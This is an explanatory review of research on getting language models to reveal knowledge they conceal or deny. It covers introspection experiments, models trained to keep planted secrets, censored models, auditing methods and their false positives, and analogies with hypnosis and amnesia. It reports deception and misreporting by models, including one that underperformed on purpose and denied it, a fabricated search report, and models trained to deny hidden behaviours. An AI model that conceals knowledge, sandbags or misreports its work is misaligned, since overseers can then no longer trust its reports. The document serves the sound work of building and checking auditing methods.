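| Poetic | 46.9% | 30.2% | about 0.5 |

The odds are the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of any other answer. If a document raised these odds by the same factor in both conditions, the multiplier in the last column would stay the same. The rise from 1.5 to 80 therefore suggests that the informative document did more than relax the model's criterion for saying yes. The 1.5 is approximate because it is calculated from two small, rounded percentages.

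The model almost never said yes in trials without an injection, although it read the same informative document in them. The document could also have acted as a demand characteristic, since it told the model that other models had detected injections, but an expectation alone would have affected trials with and without an injection.

When the question was worded accurately, the poetic document made "yes" likely even when nothing had been injected, and an injection lowered the probability. A researcher who had tested only this combination might have concluded that injections make models less likely to report them. But when the question was also poetic, asking whether any concepts were "echoing" or "reverberating", the model said yes to injections more often and identified the concept better than in any other condition. The researchers don't explain why an injection made "yes" less likely when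 the poetic document was paired with the accurate question.

An injection might also make a model say yes to anything. vgel and colleagues tested this with unrelated control questions and found only small shifts towards "yes". They also asked the model which concept they had injected. It did badly when naming the concept freely, but better when given a list of the nine concepts in random order. At the best layer, it gave the right answer a probability of 92% for "programming" and 75% for "death", but it almost never identified cats or bread.

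Overall, its choices carried 1.36 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17 (the base-2 logarithm of nine). A disturbance with no specific content could not have produced this result. However, the researchers had chosen the nine concepts partly because the model detected them well, and they read the answers from the layer that gave the best score.

### A signal that falls in the last two layers

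The researchers read those answers from layers before the model's final one. They used the logit lens, a simpler relative of the J-lens that applies the model's last step directly to an earlier layer's activations. The signal for "yes" emerged around layer 48 of 64 and peaked between layers 58 and 62, where the probability approached 100% in the best conditions. It then dropped sharply in the last two layers. The signal for the concept's identity followed a similar course.

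This may be evidence that something stops the model from reporting what it has detected. Developers may have trained the model to deny that it can introspect, or it may have learned from ordinary text that AI systems cannot. The later layers might default to a cautious answer when a question is unfamiliar. vgel and colleagues did not identify the cause.

The "yes" at layer 60 is also a logit lens reading of an intermediate layer, not the model's answer. The logit lens assumes that earlier layers represent words in the same way as the last one, which is only approximately true. The last few layers may finish working out the answer instead of blocking it. Researchers could test this by changing those layers to prevent the drop. If correct reports then rose without a matching rise in false ones, that would mean the information was there and the layers were keeping it out of the answer.

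The effect of the informative document is clearer because it changed the model's final output. With the same weights, the model almost never reported the injected information under one prompt but often did under another. This is evidence against the information being permanently unreportable, at least for these injections. Two larger open models also showed the signal and its late fall, but responded less strongly.

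### Detecting a change without knowing what it was

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argued in 2026 that surface cues can explain results like these. If so, a model may answer correctly without examining its own state in any interesting sense. For instance, an injected pattern could make the activations unusual in some general way, and the model might have learned to associate anything unusual with "yes". It would then be like the person in Kahneman's example who answers a question about shape by watching for flicker.

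Other work from 2026 partly supports this reading. According to vgel and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald repeated the injection experiments on open models and found that the models could often detect that something had been injected but could not reliably name the concept. They tended to give common words such as "apple". Michel and Lau suggested something similar about patients with blindsight.

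Lederman and Mahowald compare two ways of finding out that you are drunk. You can infer it from the room seeming to spin, or you can notice directly that you feel drunk. To separate the two in language models, they compared questions about the model itself with questions about someone else. They found evidence for both inference and more direct access, but through direct access the models could detect only that something had changed.

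A model can also confidently name an injected concept when none was injected. When Gurnee and colleagues began Sonnet 4.5's reply with a claim that it had detected an injected thought, its most likely next word was "elephant", although they hadn't injected anything. The lens showed that "elephant" was already active while the model read the question, so the answer may have reflected its activations even though it was wrong about an injection. When the researchers did inject a concept, such as lightning, the model named it in most trials. Because the reply's opening words already claimed an injection, these trials tested only whether the model could identify the concept.

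The list in the Qwen experiment may have helped for the same reason that a forced choice helps people, which is that recognising a concept among nine requires less information than producing it unaided. Lederman and Mahowald found that mentioning the injected word beforehand also helped, and took this as a sign that models infer the concept indirectly. But the Qwen model saw all nine words in every trial, so it could not have identified the right one from their presence alone.

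Training can improve both abilities. Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned models to detect injected concepts, and the best model detected 95.5% of concepts it had not been trained on and named 71.2%. This shows that the activations contain enough information for a model to learn to make such reports, though the original model may not have been able to make them.

### Wrong explanations in models and people

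A model may have better access to a result than to the steps that produced it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the approximate size of the sum, while another worked out that its last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. But when asked how it had found the answer, the model described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, as taught in school.

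Like the model that concealed the user's gender, this model learned the two behaviours separately. It learned to add by predicting correct sums and to explain addition by reading people's explanations, so the mismatch can be explained without assuming that the model has a motive to conceal anything.

People make similar mistakes. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. But the effect appears only in the group's choices, so the experiment cannot show which shoppers were mistaken about their reasons.

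Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with common-sense theories about what causes such behaviour. Their evidence was that people's explanations of their own responses often matched the guesses of observers who had only read about the situation. Even a correct explanation is not good evidence of introspection if an outsider could have given the same one.

Gurnee and colleagues asked several Claude models to describe their stream of consciousness and found that removing part of the J-space made the descriptions much more mechanical. The same thing happened when the models described another person's experience, such as opening a letter after years without hearing from the sender. The J-space seems to support writing about experience in general, so we can infer little from the change about whether the models were describing an inner state of their own.

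Some self-reports may still be reliable despite these failures. Dehaene and Naccache note that people can introspect on some mental processes, mainly slow, step-by-step ones. Something similar may hold for arithmetic in models. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successive layers. The model's wrong account of carrying a 1 concerns how it performs a single addition, so it gives little reason to doubt that a model could report an intermediate total such as 21.

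## Whether elicitation methods recover what a model denies knowing

Elicitation methods are most useful on questions whose answers nobody can check, but researchers cannot train them directly on those questions. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system performs the actions whose forecast video looks best to people. Some of those actions might let a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows it in place.

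The predictor must account for the tampering to forecast the video correctly, so its internal computations must contain some information about it. Researchers could add a reporter, a component that reads those computations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. They would train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to know the right answer, and hope it also answers honestly in situations people cannot follow.

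At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly in training. A direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and reports that the diamond is inside a robber's bag. A human simulator instead reports what a person watching the video would believe. In simple situations that person would be right, so both reporters give the same answers. When the tampering is good enough to fool a viewer, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe.

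Christiano and colleagues do not claim to know whether training would produce the direct translator or the simulator. However, mistakes by the people who supply the training answers would favour the simulator. If they get 10 of 1,000 questions wrong, the direct translator matches 990 of their answers, while a simulator that reproduces their mistakes matches all 1,000.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. It compares a world in which the diamond is safe with one in which someone has stolen it and hacked the camera to show the same picture. A human simulator gives the same answers in both worlds because it relies on the video, so the proposal would count against it. But a reporter could also earn the reward by changing its answer for a reason that has nothing to do with the diamond.

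### Models with a planted secret

Researchers can measure how well a method works if they plant the hidden fact themselves. Besides the model that conceals the user's gender, Cywiński and colleagues trained three models to give hints about a secret word ("gold", "moon" or "flag") without stating it. The word never appeared in the training data, so each model had to infer it from examples of hints. They trained another model to follow instructions written in Base64, a standard code that turns text into letters, digits and a few symbols. Given an encoded instruction to write in the style of a telegram, it might answer a question about smartphones in that style but refuse to say what the encoded text meant.

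Before trying to extract each model's secret, the researchers checked that the model used it. The secret-word models had to give a hint about any word they chose, and the encoded-instruction model had to follow 20 instructions that were not in its training data. All the models did much better than the untuned originals, and about as well as the originals did when the prompt stated the secret. Without this check, a failure to extract a secret could have meant that the model had learned only to refuse.

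A smaller language model then acted as auditor. It received one exchange with the secret-keeping model, the output of an elicitation method, and a description of the kind of secret to look for. It had one guess if the secret was the word or the gender, and five if it was the instruction.

Some of the methods used only text. Researchers wrote the opening of the model's reply and let the model continue it, or had the model write the user's next message. Other methods gave the auditor information about the model's activations. The logit lens, for instance, lists the words that score highest at a middle layer. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits activations into separate features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic and come with a short description.

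The table gives average results for exchanges in which someone asked the model directly for its secret. For the encoded instruction, the figure is another model's score, out of 100, for how close the auditor's best guess came to the real meaning.

| What the auditor received | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange only | 1% | 13 | 50% |
| Also a reply continued from a pre-written opening | 4% | 96 | 95% |
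| Also a user's message written by the model | 7% | 97 | 98% |
| Also words from the logit lens | 4% | 21 | 66% |
| Also the words closest to the activations | 3% | 52 | 58% |
| Also descriptions of active features | 1% | 26 | 87% |

The two text methods almost always worked for the instruction and the gender. Readings of the activations helped less, although feature descriptions did well for gender. Adding random noise to the activations to try to disrupt the concealment made little difference.

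No method in the table did well on the secret word. When the model continued a pre-written opening, it rarely refused, but it usually named a wrong word, such as "secret". An auditor who did not already know the answer might have accepted that word as a confession. Cywiński and colleagues think training had suppressed the English word itself. Their success rate rose sharply when they kept the opening but asked for the word in another language, which suggests the model had the concept but could not easily produce its English name.

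Accuracy also depended on the wording of the opening. The researchers tried ten openings on the gender models, using a separate set of questions. The best was right 88% of the time, and the other nine were right between 45% and 71% of the time. Choosing the best was fair because they then tested it on new questions. But an auditor who doesn't know the secret cannot choose an opening by its accuracy, and might use one that does no better than guessing.

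These results include thousands of answers, but they come from six models built from only two originals, so they are weak evidence of how the methods would work on other models or secrets. Cywiński and colleagues also acknowledge that a person or a capable model might have discovered the secrets through ordinary conversation.

### Why a refusal may not contain the secret

Reading the model's activations worked much better for finding the secret word when the model was giving hints. The auditor identified the word from the hint alone 42% of the time, and adding the logit lens raised this to 84%. When the model was responding to direct demands for the word, the lens raised the auditor's success rate only from 1% to 4%.

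This difference makes sense because a model needs the word to write a useful hint but can write the same refusal whatever the word is, so its activations need not carry the word during a refusal. Failing to find the word in those activations is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't have it. It is better to examine activations while the model performs a task that requires the word.

Readings for the user's gender did not weaken in this way. The logit lens was right 68% of the time on ordinary requests and 66% on direct questions. The researchers took these readings at words such as "my" in the user's message, where they expected the model to represent facts about the user. A question about the user's gender may also be more likely to activate that information than a demand for an unnamed word.

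How researchers train a secret-keeping model can make its secret unrealistically easy to find. For an earlier draft of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word and gender models only on the secret material. A model fine-tuned on little except conversations about gold may develop activations that are biased towards gold whatever it is writing. The researchers concluded that this bias had inflated the success of activation readings on the secret word, and they retrained the models with ten times as many unrelated exchanges as secret ones. The low figures for the word come from the retrained models.

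An earlier workshop paper, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, studied only the secret-word model and found both text methods and activation readings effective. The later results show how much such a finding can depend on the training data and on when researchers read the activations.

A reading can also identify the topic but not the answer. In the model trained to treat its user as male, the words closest to the activations often included female terms, sometimes ranked above male terms. Cywiński and colleagues think this happens because the model represents the two genders in similar ways. An auditor who saw a few female terms could correctly conclude that the model was processing gender and still get the user's gender wrong.

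### Censored models

Auditors of ordinary models have no planted secret to check their results against. Cywiński and colleagues mention a test in which OpenAI's o3 model deliberately did badly on a fictional evaluation and then denied it. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 made up a report of search results. In such cases, it can be hard to establish what information the model had when it gave the false answer.

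In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) partly avoided this problem by studying models from Chinese developers that often refuse or give false answers on politically sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The same models sometimes answer correctly, so they must have at least some of the relevant information, which the researchers had not trained them to conceal.

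The researchers began with 960 questions on 12 topics and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used 10 to adjust their methods and 90 for the main test. To establish the correct answers, they had an uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini, answer each question 20 times. They kept the facts that appeared at least three times and that another model confirmed, leaving more than 1,500 facts.

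If questions are chosen because a model has just answered them badly, it may do better on them next time by chance, an effect called regression to the mean. To avoid counting this as an improvement, the researchers generated ten new answers per question without any elicitation method and measured the model's accuracy on those. It is harder to avoid the problem that a censored model may never have learned the facts it fails to mention, even if GPT-4.1-mini knows them.

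The largest gain came in Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the smaller of the two main models. Across ten ordinary answers per question, its answers correctly gave 26% of the facts. Fine-tuning the model on examples of honest answers raised this to 73%. None of the examples concerned the censored topics, so the training could not have taught the model the missing facts. This is strong evidence that the model already held much of the information.

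Several methods that need no training also helped. In one, the researchers placed 16 truthful answers to other questions before the sensitive question. In another, they let the model continue plain text instead of replying in a chat. Both methods considerably improved the honesty of three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B, which had scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty. But no method stopped all the false answers in any model.

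It is less clear that the methods worked by encouraging honesty. Adding ordinary chat exchanges unrelated to truthfulness before the question also made answers much more truthful. So did fine-tuning on an ordinary chat dataset, though less than fine-tuning on honest answers. When the researchers replaced the replies in that dataset with ones written by DeepSeek, honesty fell. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that some of their best methods mainly impair the model's ability to hide information. An auditor can still use such a method, but its success does not show that the model has become more honest in general.

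A method's success on one model also doesn't reliably predict its success on another. Having the model write the user's next message was the best way to discover the user's gender in the experiment with planted secrets, and Casademunt and colleagues cite earlier audits where it worked, including Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.5. But on both Qwen3 models, it produced less honest text than simply asking the question.

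### Models as judges of their own false answers

Casademunt and colleagues also asked the censored models to judge their own earlier answers. When the researchers presented the answers as another model's, both models distinguished truthful from untruthful ones almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini, whose performance the researchers used as an estimate of the best achievable result. So a model could write a false answer and then classify it as false when told that another model had written it.

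This pattern fits withholding better than a lack of access. If the model could not use the correct information in any verbal report, it should also have failed to judge the answer. But it might have relied partly on style, because censored answers often resemble official statements and the model may have learned to associate that tone with unreliable claims. Researchers could check for this by testing false answers in a neutral tone and true ones in an official tone. The test was also easier than judging every answer, because the researchers left out responses that their measures of honesty rated inconsistently.

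Asking for a confession worked less well. The researchers asked the model whether its last reply had contained inaccurate or biased statements. Qwen3-32B detected many false answers but also confessed to false statements in many truthful ones. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones, so its confessions were worse than chance at detecting lies. The researchers would have missed this if they had counted only confessions to false answers.

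The researchers also trained a simple classifier on activations, as a test that needs less compute. Its training examples came in pairs. The model's statement was the same in both examples, but the user had asked for accurate information in one and false information in the other. The classifier did nearly as well as self-judgment for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking but less well for Qwen3-32B. Because neither the examples nor the instructions concerned censorship, this result suggests that the activations distinguish true from false statements in more than one setting.

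### Facts a model recognises but does not produce

A model can also fail to state a fact that nobody trained it to hide. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compared what three openly available models stated with what their activations contained. They asked roughly 1,700 questions about who married whom, who wrote a book, which company made a product and which label released a record. For each question, they collected 1,000 answers from each model and added the correct answer if it was missing.

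They then scored every answer and looked at all the pairs made up of one correct answer and one incorrect one:

knowledge = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

This measure resembles a series of forced choices between a right answer and a wrong one. The researchers applied it to scores based on the model's output and to scores from a linear classifier that read the model's activations, so they compared both kinds of knowledge on one scale.

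For example, they asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. The model strongly favoured "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58. The researchers paired each of two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of four incorrect ones, making eight pairs. The model was more likely to write the correct answer than the incorrect one in three of the pairs. When the researchers asked it whether each answer was true, the correct one scored higher in five. The classifier ranked the correct answer higher in all eight.

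Across all the questions, the classifier's score was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best score from the model's output. For example, if the output ranked 50% of pairs correctly, a 40% gain would mean that the classifier ranked 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. The researchers tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

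On 9% of the questions, the classifier scored the correct answer above every incorrect one, even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

Part of the gap between classifier and output could come from the classifier's training. It learned from answers labelled correct or incorrect, on questions about the same four subjects, and might have picked up which kinds of answer tend to be right. The output scores involved no such training. A fairer comparison would use the same labelled examples to train the model to state which answers are true.

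However, the classifier's training makes the extreme cases harder to explain away. Its examples of correct answers were the model's most likely replies, while its examples of incorrect answers came from more random sampling. Any resulting bias probably favoured answers that the model produces readily, so it should have lowered the ranking of an answer that the model never produced.

Gekhman and colleagues count knowledge as hidden only if an internal score outperforms every possible score based on the model's output, but in practice they could test only three output-based scores. Asking the model whether an answer was true always worked better than measuring how likely the model was to write it, and some other question might close more of the gap with the internal score.

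The experiment also doesn't show that the hidden information affects anything the model does. In the vault example, the predictor uses information about the tampering to forecast the video. Here, a classifier can find a difference between right and wrong answers in the activations, but the model may not use it. The information was only modestly useful to the researchers. When they used the classifier to choose among 1,000 answers, accuracy rose from 21% to 24%. It would have risen to 32% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

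### What a method finds when nothing is hidden

A trustworthy method needs a low false-positive rate as well as a high success rate on models with secrets. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 answers, 50 of which are false, with a lie detector that catches 90% of false answers but also flags 20% of true ones. It will flag 45 false answers and 190 true ones, so only 19% of the flagged answers will be false. If it flags just 1% of true answers, about 83% of the flagged answers will be false. Casademunt and colleagues set their activation classifiers to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary chat replies. But true answers about sensitive subjects may resemble false ones more than ordinary chat does, so the classifiers could flag more than 1% of them.

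*Seamless Deception* (Ashok, Armstrong and May, 2026) tested whether a model's writing on unrelated subjects reveals that it is concealing knowledge. It found that concealment was harder to detect in larger models when a prompt had caused it, but not when training had. The paper also adapted an existing lie-detection method in which a model answers a fixed set of yes-or-no questions. The adapted method wrongly classified an honest model as a concealer.

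Even the best results may reflect damage from training rather than concealment. The models trained to hide a subject wrote less fluently and repeated themselves more than the original models. A classifier could learn to recognise these flaws without detecting hidden knowledge. To rule that out, researchers would need a comparison model that had received a similar amount of training but had not been trained to hide anything.

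For comparison, Cywiński and colleagues gave the auditor activation readings from the original, untuned models, along with exchanges in which the secret-keeping models answered ordinary requests. If the secret-keeping models' readings helped only by drawing attention to clues in the text, the untuned models' readings should have helped too.

| Ordinary requests | Exchange only | With readings from the secret-keeping model | With readings from the untuned model |
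|---|---|---|---|
| Secret word (logit lens) | 42% | 84% | 19% |
| Encoded instruction (closest words) | 24 | 49 | 27 |
| User's gender (feature descriptions) | 52% | 85% | 50% |

Readings from the untuned models did not help the auditor guess the gender, and they made guesses of the word much worse. This is good evidence that the useful readings reflected the secrets. The untuned readings helped slightly with the instruction because the untuned model could already decode some Base64.

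The researchers did not report the same control for pre-written openings, which had produced their best results. An untuned model might also complete a sentence about the user's gender by guessing. However, the researchers averaged their results over two models, one trained to treat the user as female and the other as male. A method that always produced "female" would score 100% on one and 0% on the other, averaging 50%. Pre-written openings averaged 95%, which requires at least 90% accuracy on each model.

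The score of 96 out of 100 for the encoded instruction is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge, because the instruction was in the prompt and anyone with a Base64 decoder could have read it. The researchers chose an auditor that could not decode it so that the task would not be trivial. The pre-written opening overcame the model's refusal to decode the text, but an untuned model might have decoded it on request.

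The auditor knew what kind of secret to look for and had to guess one, without the option of concluding that the model had no secret. These experiments show how well the methods help an auditor choose between possible secrets, but not how often an auditor using them would wrongly conclude that an honest model has one. Concept-injection experiments avoid this gap by including trials in which researchers inject nothing.

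### When the method supplies the answer

One of the best methods for the censored models used a persona. The researchers gave the model a text that contrasted a censored AI system with an unbiased one, and let it write the unbiased system's reply. The text indicated that a truthful answer should depart from the government's account. A model could follow that cue by inventing accusations, even if it had no information about the subject.

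The fact list partly guards against this. One question asked which symbols people in China use to remember the Tiananmen Square events, and the listed answers included candles and the Goddess of Democracy statue. An instruction to be unbiased does not supply those details, so the model must have had them already. But the list shows only which known facts an answer states or contradicts, so an invented detail that conflicts with nothing on the list would not count as a contradiction, although it might lower the overall honesty score.

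Researchers could measure how much the persona adds by using the same text to ask about events that never happened, or about subjects on which the official account is correct. If the unbiased persona still describes a cover-up, the auditor cannot treat its other claims as knowledge without checking them. The auditor must also read the whole output carefully, because the models often wrote more false statements as examples of what the censored system would say.

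A similar problem arises when a second language model describes the first one's activations. Such descriptions could be easier to use than lists of words, but the second model may add its own knowledge to them. If the first model is processing a question about the capital of France, the second might detect the subject and supply "Paris" itself. The description would then contain the correct answer even if the first model had no information about it.

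A simple classifier has much less room to store facts. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* used such classifiers on models trained to make systematic errors only when the prompt contained the name "Bob". Classifiers reading the middle layers usually indicated the correct answer even when the model gave the wrong one. This shows that they were not merely predicting the model's output, but they can answer only the kind of question researchers trained them on.

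Researchers can test a describing model by pairing activations with a conversation that suggests a different answer, much as tests of facilitated communication showed the typist and the helper different pictures. For example, they could give it activations from the model whose secret word is "moon", together with a conversation full of hints about gold. Answering "moon" would show that it used the activations, while "gold" would show that it relied on the conversation. They should also give it activations from a model with no secret word and count how often it names one anyway.

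## Whether the human findings support the methods used on models

The human findings could support elicitation methods through an argument from analogy:

1. People hold knowledge that they cannot report.
2. An indirect measure reaches that knowledge.
3. Language models resemble people in the relevant way.
4. So an indirect measure will reach what models deny knowing.

The evidence supports a modest form of premise 1. People with posthypnotic amnesia recited a word list once they heard the cue, and amnesic patients improved at tasks they did not remember practising. Researchers still disagree about whether the hypnotised subjects were unable or unwilling to recall the words, but nobody had told the patients to forget.

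Premise 2 holds for only some indirect measures. Priming revealed what amnesic patients had retained, and forced choices what patients with blindsight had registered. But answers from a pendulum were no more accurate than guessing, hypnotised witnesses added more errors than facts, and facilitated communication produced the helper's words. Researchers could usually tell good measures from bad ones only because they knew what the person had seen or learned. So the premise should be that some indirect measures reveal some of the knowledge people cannot report, and the argument then gives an auditor no reason to trust any particular method.

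The conclusion also assumes that the model has knowledge it doesn't report. Models truthfully deny knowing many things, and no method can extract knowledge that a model doesn't have.

### The comparison with hypnosis

Riva, Wiederhold and Mantovani (2025), in *Automatic minds*, argue for something like premise 3. They compare hypnotised people with language models and find three similarities. Both respond automatically. Hypnotised people act on suggestions without feeling that they decided to, and a model computes each token in a single pass through its network. Both also monitor themselves poorly, so hypnotised people confidently report false memories and models generate confident falsehoods. Finally, both depend heavily on context. A hypnotist's suggestion can override what a person knows, and instructions hidden in a text can override the ones a model received earlier.

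Riva and colleagues explain these similarities using a theory of attention by the psychologists Donald Norman and Tim Shallice. In this theory, one system resolves routine competition between possible actions, and a supervisory system intervenes when a situation is new or difficult. According to the review, hypnosis weakens the supervisory system, and a model doesn't have one.

That difference weakens the analogy between people and models where it would be most useful, in the recovery of forgotten words on a cue. If people recover the words because a suspended form of control resumes, a model without such control could not recover knowledge in the same way.

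The review compares published findings about hypnosis with published findings about models, and reports no new experiment. Such a comparison can suggest hypotheses but is hard to disprove. For example, the review cites studies in which a brain region that detects errors was less active under hypnosis. It also mentions that this region is sometimes more active in highly hypnotisable people, and suggests that their brains detect the conflict but cannot correct it. Both results are therefore compatible with poor monitoring.

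In an article for 360info, Riva also counts a later Anthropic study as support for the comparison with hypnosis. The study found fragile and inconsistent self-monitoring in models, which Riva calls a rudimentary "hidden observer". But a model could report some of its internal states and miss others without resembling a hypnotised person.

The three similarities are also too general to support premise 3. A system that responds automatically, checks itself poorly and follows its context might know much more than it reports, or it might equally report everything it knows and invent the rest. The argument works only if reports are missing for similar reasons in people and models, which Riva and colleagues do not show. They call the parallels functional, not literal, and stress that a hypnotised person has a body, emotions and a lifetime of memories.

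A stronger case would use human research to make a prediction that could turn out false for models. Amnesia research suggests looking for knowledge in tasks that use it, and methods for reading a secret word from a model did work better when the model was giving hints than when it was refusing to answer. But the same difference should appear in any system that needs the word to write a hint, whether or not the system resembles a person.

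### Differences that affect the tests

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Planted truth | Researchers can teach a word list, but cannot check a pain rating against the pain | Researchers can train in a secret and compare the model with a copy that lacks it |
| Access to internals | Brain imaging and skin conductance give coarse, indirect signs | Researchers can record every activation if they have the model's weights |
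| Exact reruns | A person remembers the earlier test | The same model can start afresh with one word of the prompt changed |
| Trained denial | Nobody trains amnesic patients to deny their memories | Developers may train a model to give a denial whatever its activations contain |
| Sensitivity to suggestion | Varies between people, and researchers can screen for it | Small changes of wording can reverse an answer |

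Researchers who study models can plant a secret in a model and rerun it exactly, so they can run better experiments than hypnosis researchers could. They can train two copies on the same material except for the secret, a closer match than Orne could get between simulators and hypnotized subjects. They can also ask one run of a model a leading question and another a neutral one, whereas a person who has heard about a hidden observer cannot forget the description before the next test.

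Auditors cannot always see a model's internals. Cywiński and colleagues noted in 2025 that outside auditors could generally only send text to an unreleased model and read its replies.

Training models to deny things makes them harder to interpret. *AuditBench* (2026) describes versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or a secret loyalty in international politics. After the researchers trained the models not to confess, those that had learned their behaviour from documents still confessed more readily than those that had learned it from example conversations. How often a model denies something therefore depends partly on how its developers trained it, as well as on its hidden behaviour.

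### The nearest human case for each kind of model

A model trained to keep a secret is most like a person who deliberately withholds something. The comparison holds whether or not the model intends anything, because in both cases the answer is available but kept out of the reply. Researchers should therefore look for conditions in which the reason for withholding no longer applies. An appeal for honesty may remove that reason for a person. Having the model continue a reply that the researcher had begun worked for models that concealed the user's gender, but not for models with a secret word.

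Information that a model uses but cannot report, however it is asked, would be closer to blindsight. The best candidates so far do not quite meet this standard, because a model reported the line length it had been tracking after a single question, and the model that named the wrong language did so only after researchers edited its activations. The comparison with blindsight is also uncertain, since some patients may see faintly but not call it seeing.

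When a prompt or a second model supplies the answer, the nearest human case is facilitated communication. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) studied methods that feed one model's activations into a second model, which describes them in words. They ran what amounts to the test in which the facilitator and the person being helped see different pictures, though they do not make that comparison.

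The researchers began with questions that earlier studies had used to show that such methods work, such as which currency a country uses. A model that received only the text, without the activations, did at least as well. With Llama, it was right 64% of the time, the same as the better of the two methods. With a second model, Ministral, it was right 68% of the time, against 61%. A good score on these questions therefore could not show that the describing model had learned anything from the activations.

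Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the first model on biographies of invented people, including each person's country and favourite food. When the names and details were fantasy, the describing model got none of the details right, although the first model had learned them. In another version, the researchers used realistic names but shuffled the details so that they no longer fitted the background each name suggested. The describing model's answers matched the original details better than the shuffled ones that the first model had learned. It gave the answers it would have guessed anyway, much as facilitators named the picture on their own side of the screen.

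The researchers also reversed the arrangement by teaching the fantasy biographies only to the describing model. If it had relied on the activations, it should have been unable to answer. Averaged over six kinds of detail, the two methods were right 37% and 27% of the time, compared with 35% and 24% when both models had learned such biographies. Each kind of detail had at most ten possible values, so lucky guesses account for some of the correct answers. The comparison is rough because the two experiments may have tested different invented people, but it gives no sign that the other model's knowledge helped.

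These experiments used two methods and models with about 8 billion parameters, so other describing models may do better. Until one passes such a test, auditors could follow the rule for facilitated communication. In *A Number of Organizations Caution Against Use of FC and RPM*, ASHA, the American association for speech and hearing professionals, advises people not to treat the typed messages as coming from the disabled person.

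### Three uses of the human research

Amnesic patients show that a system can hold information that affects its behaviour but is missing from its reports. These findings add almost nothing to the case that models can do this, because researchers have shown it more directly by training models that use a fact and deny having it.

Human research can also suggest methods to try. Riva and colleagues propose, among others, looking for delayed or inconsistent answers when a model's goals conflict, and testing whether a later cue triggers a dormant goal. These are reasonable experiments, but their origin in hypnosis research is not evidence that they will work. Having a model continue a reply that someone else started was among the best methods for models with planted secrets, even though it has no clear human counterpart.

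One of the review's proposals shows how the analogy can mislead. Drawing partly on the hidden observer, the review suggests pressing models to assess their own confidence, uncertainty or motives to expose hidden representations or deceptive strategies. But when Spanos changed the description of the hidden part, people's reports from it changed too. The review also says models are extremely sensitive to wording, so they should be at least as likely as people to produce whatever the question implies.

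The human findings are still useful for work on models, but only as a source of controls. These controls guard against mistakes by the questioner, such as leaking the answer, noticing only the successes or forgetting what results to expect by chance. People can make these mistakes whatever they are questioning, so the controls do not depend on premise 3.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, make a similar case using attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. But researchers noted the most impressive signs without working out how often apt combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every interaction between his chimpanzee Nim and its trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

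An auditor who gets a striking confession from a model is in the same position as the people who saw Washoe sign "water bird". To interpret the confession, the auditor needs to know how many other outputs the method produced and how often a model with no secret confesses when given the same prompt.

Summerfield and colleagues apply the lesson to research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that conflict with what people want. In one experiment they discuss, researchers told a model to answer dangerous questions either correctly or wrongly. The model did worse when told to answer wrongly, which shows that it can follow the instruction, but not that it would hide its abilities without one. Elicitation experiments have the same problem when a prompt tells a model to reveal its hidden side.

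Several controls from earlier human studies transfer directly:

- Researchers can change the planted secret and keep the questions the same. If the method works, its answers should follow the secret.
- They can instruct a model with no secret to act as if it had one, as Orne instructed his simulators. If an auditor cannot tell its output from that of a real secret-keeper, the output is not evidence of a secret.
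- They can keep the auditor from knowing which models have secrets, so that the auditor's expectations cannot shape the questions.

Human research can also suggest the wrong control. For example, a control for fatigue would be pointless with a model that starts each run afresh. But a researcher can usually see this from how the model works, without deciding how much it resembles a person.

### What a denial and a positive result are worth

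Models without secrets also deny having them, so a denial is evidence of a secret only if models that have one deny it more often. An auditor may overlook this and treat a denial as suspicious, especially after reading about models that developers trained to deny things.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 models hold a certain secret. When asked, 10 of the 50 admit it and the other 40 deny it, as do all 950 models without the secret. A denial then slightly lowers the chance that a model holds the secret, from 5% to about 4% (40 in 990).

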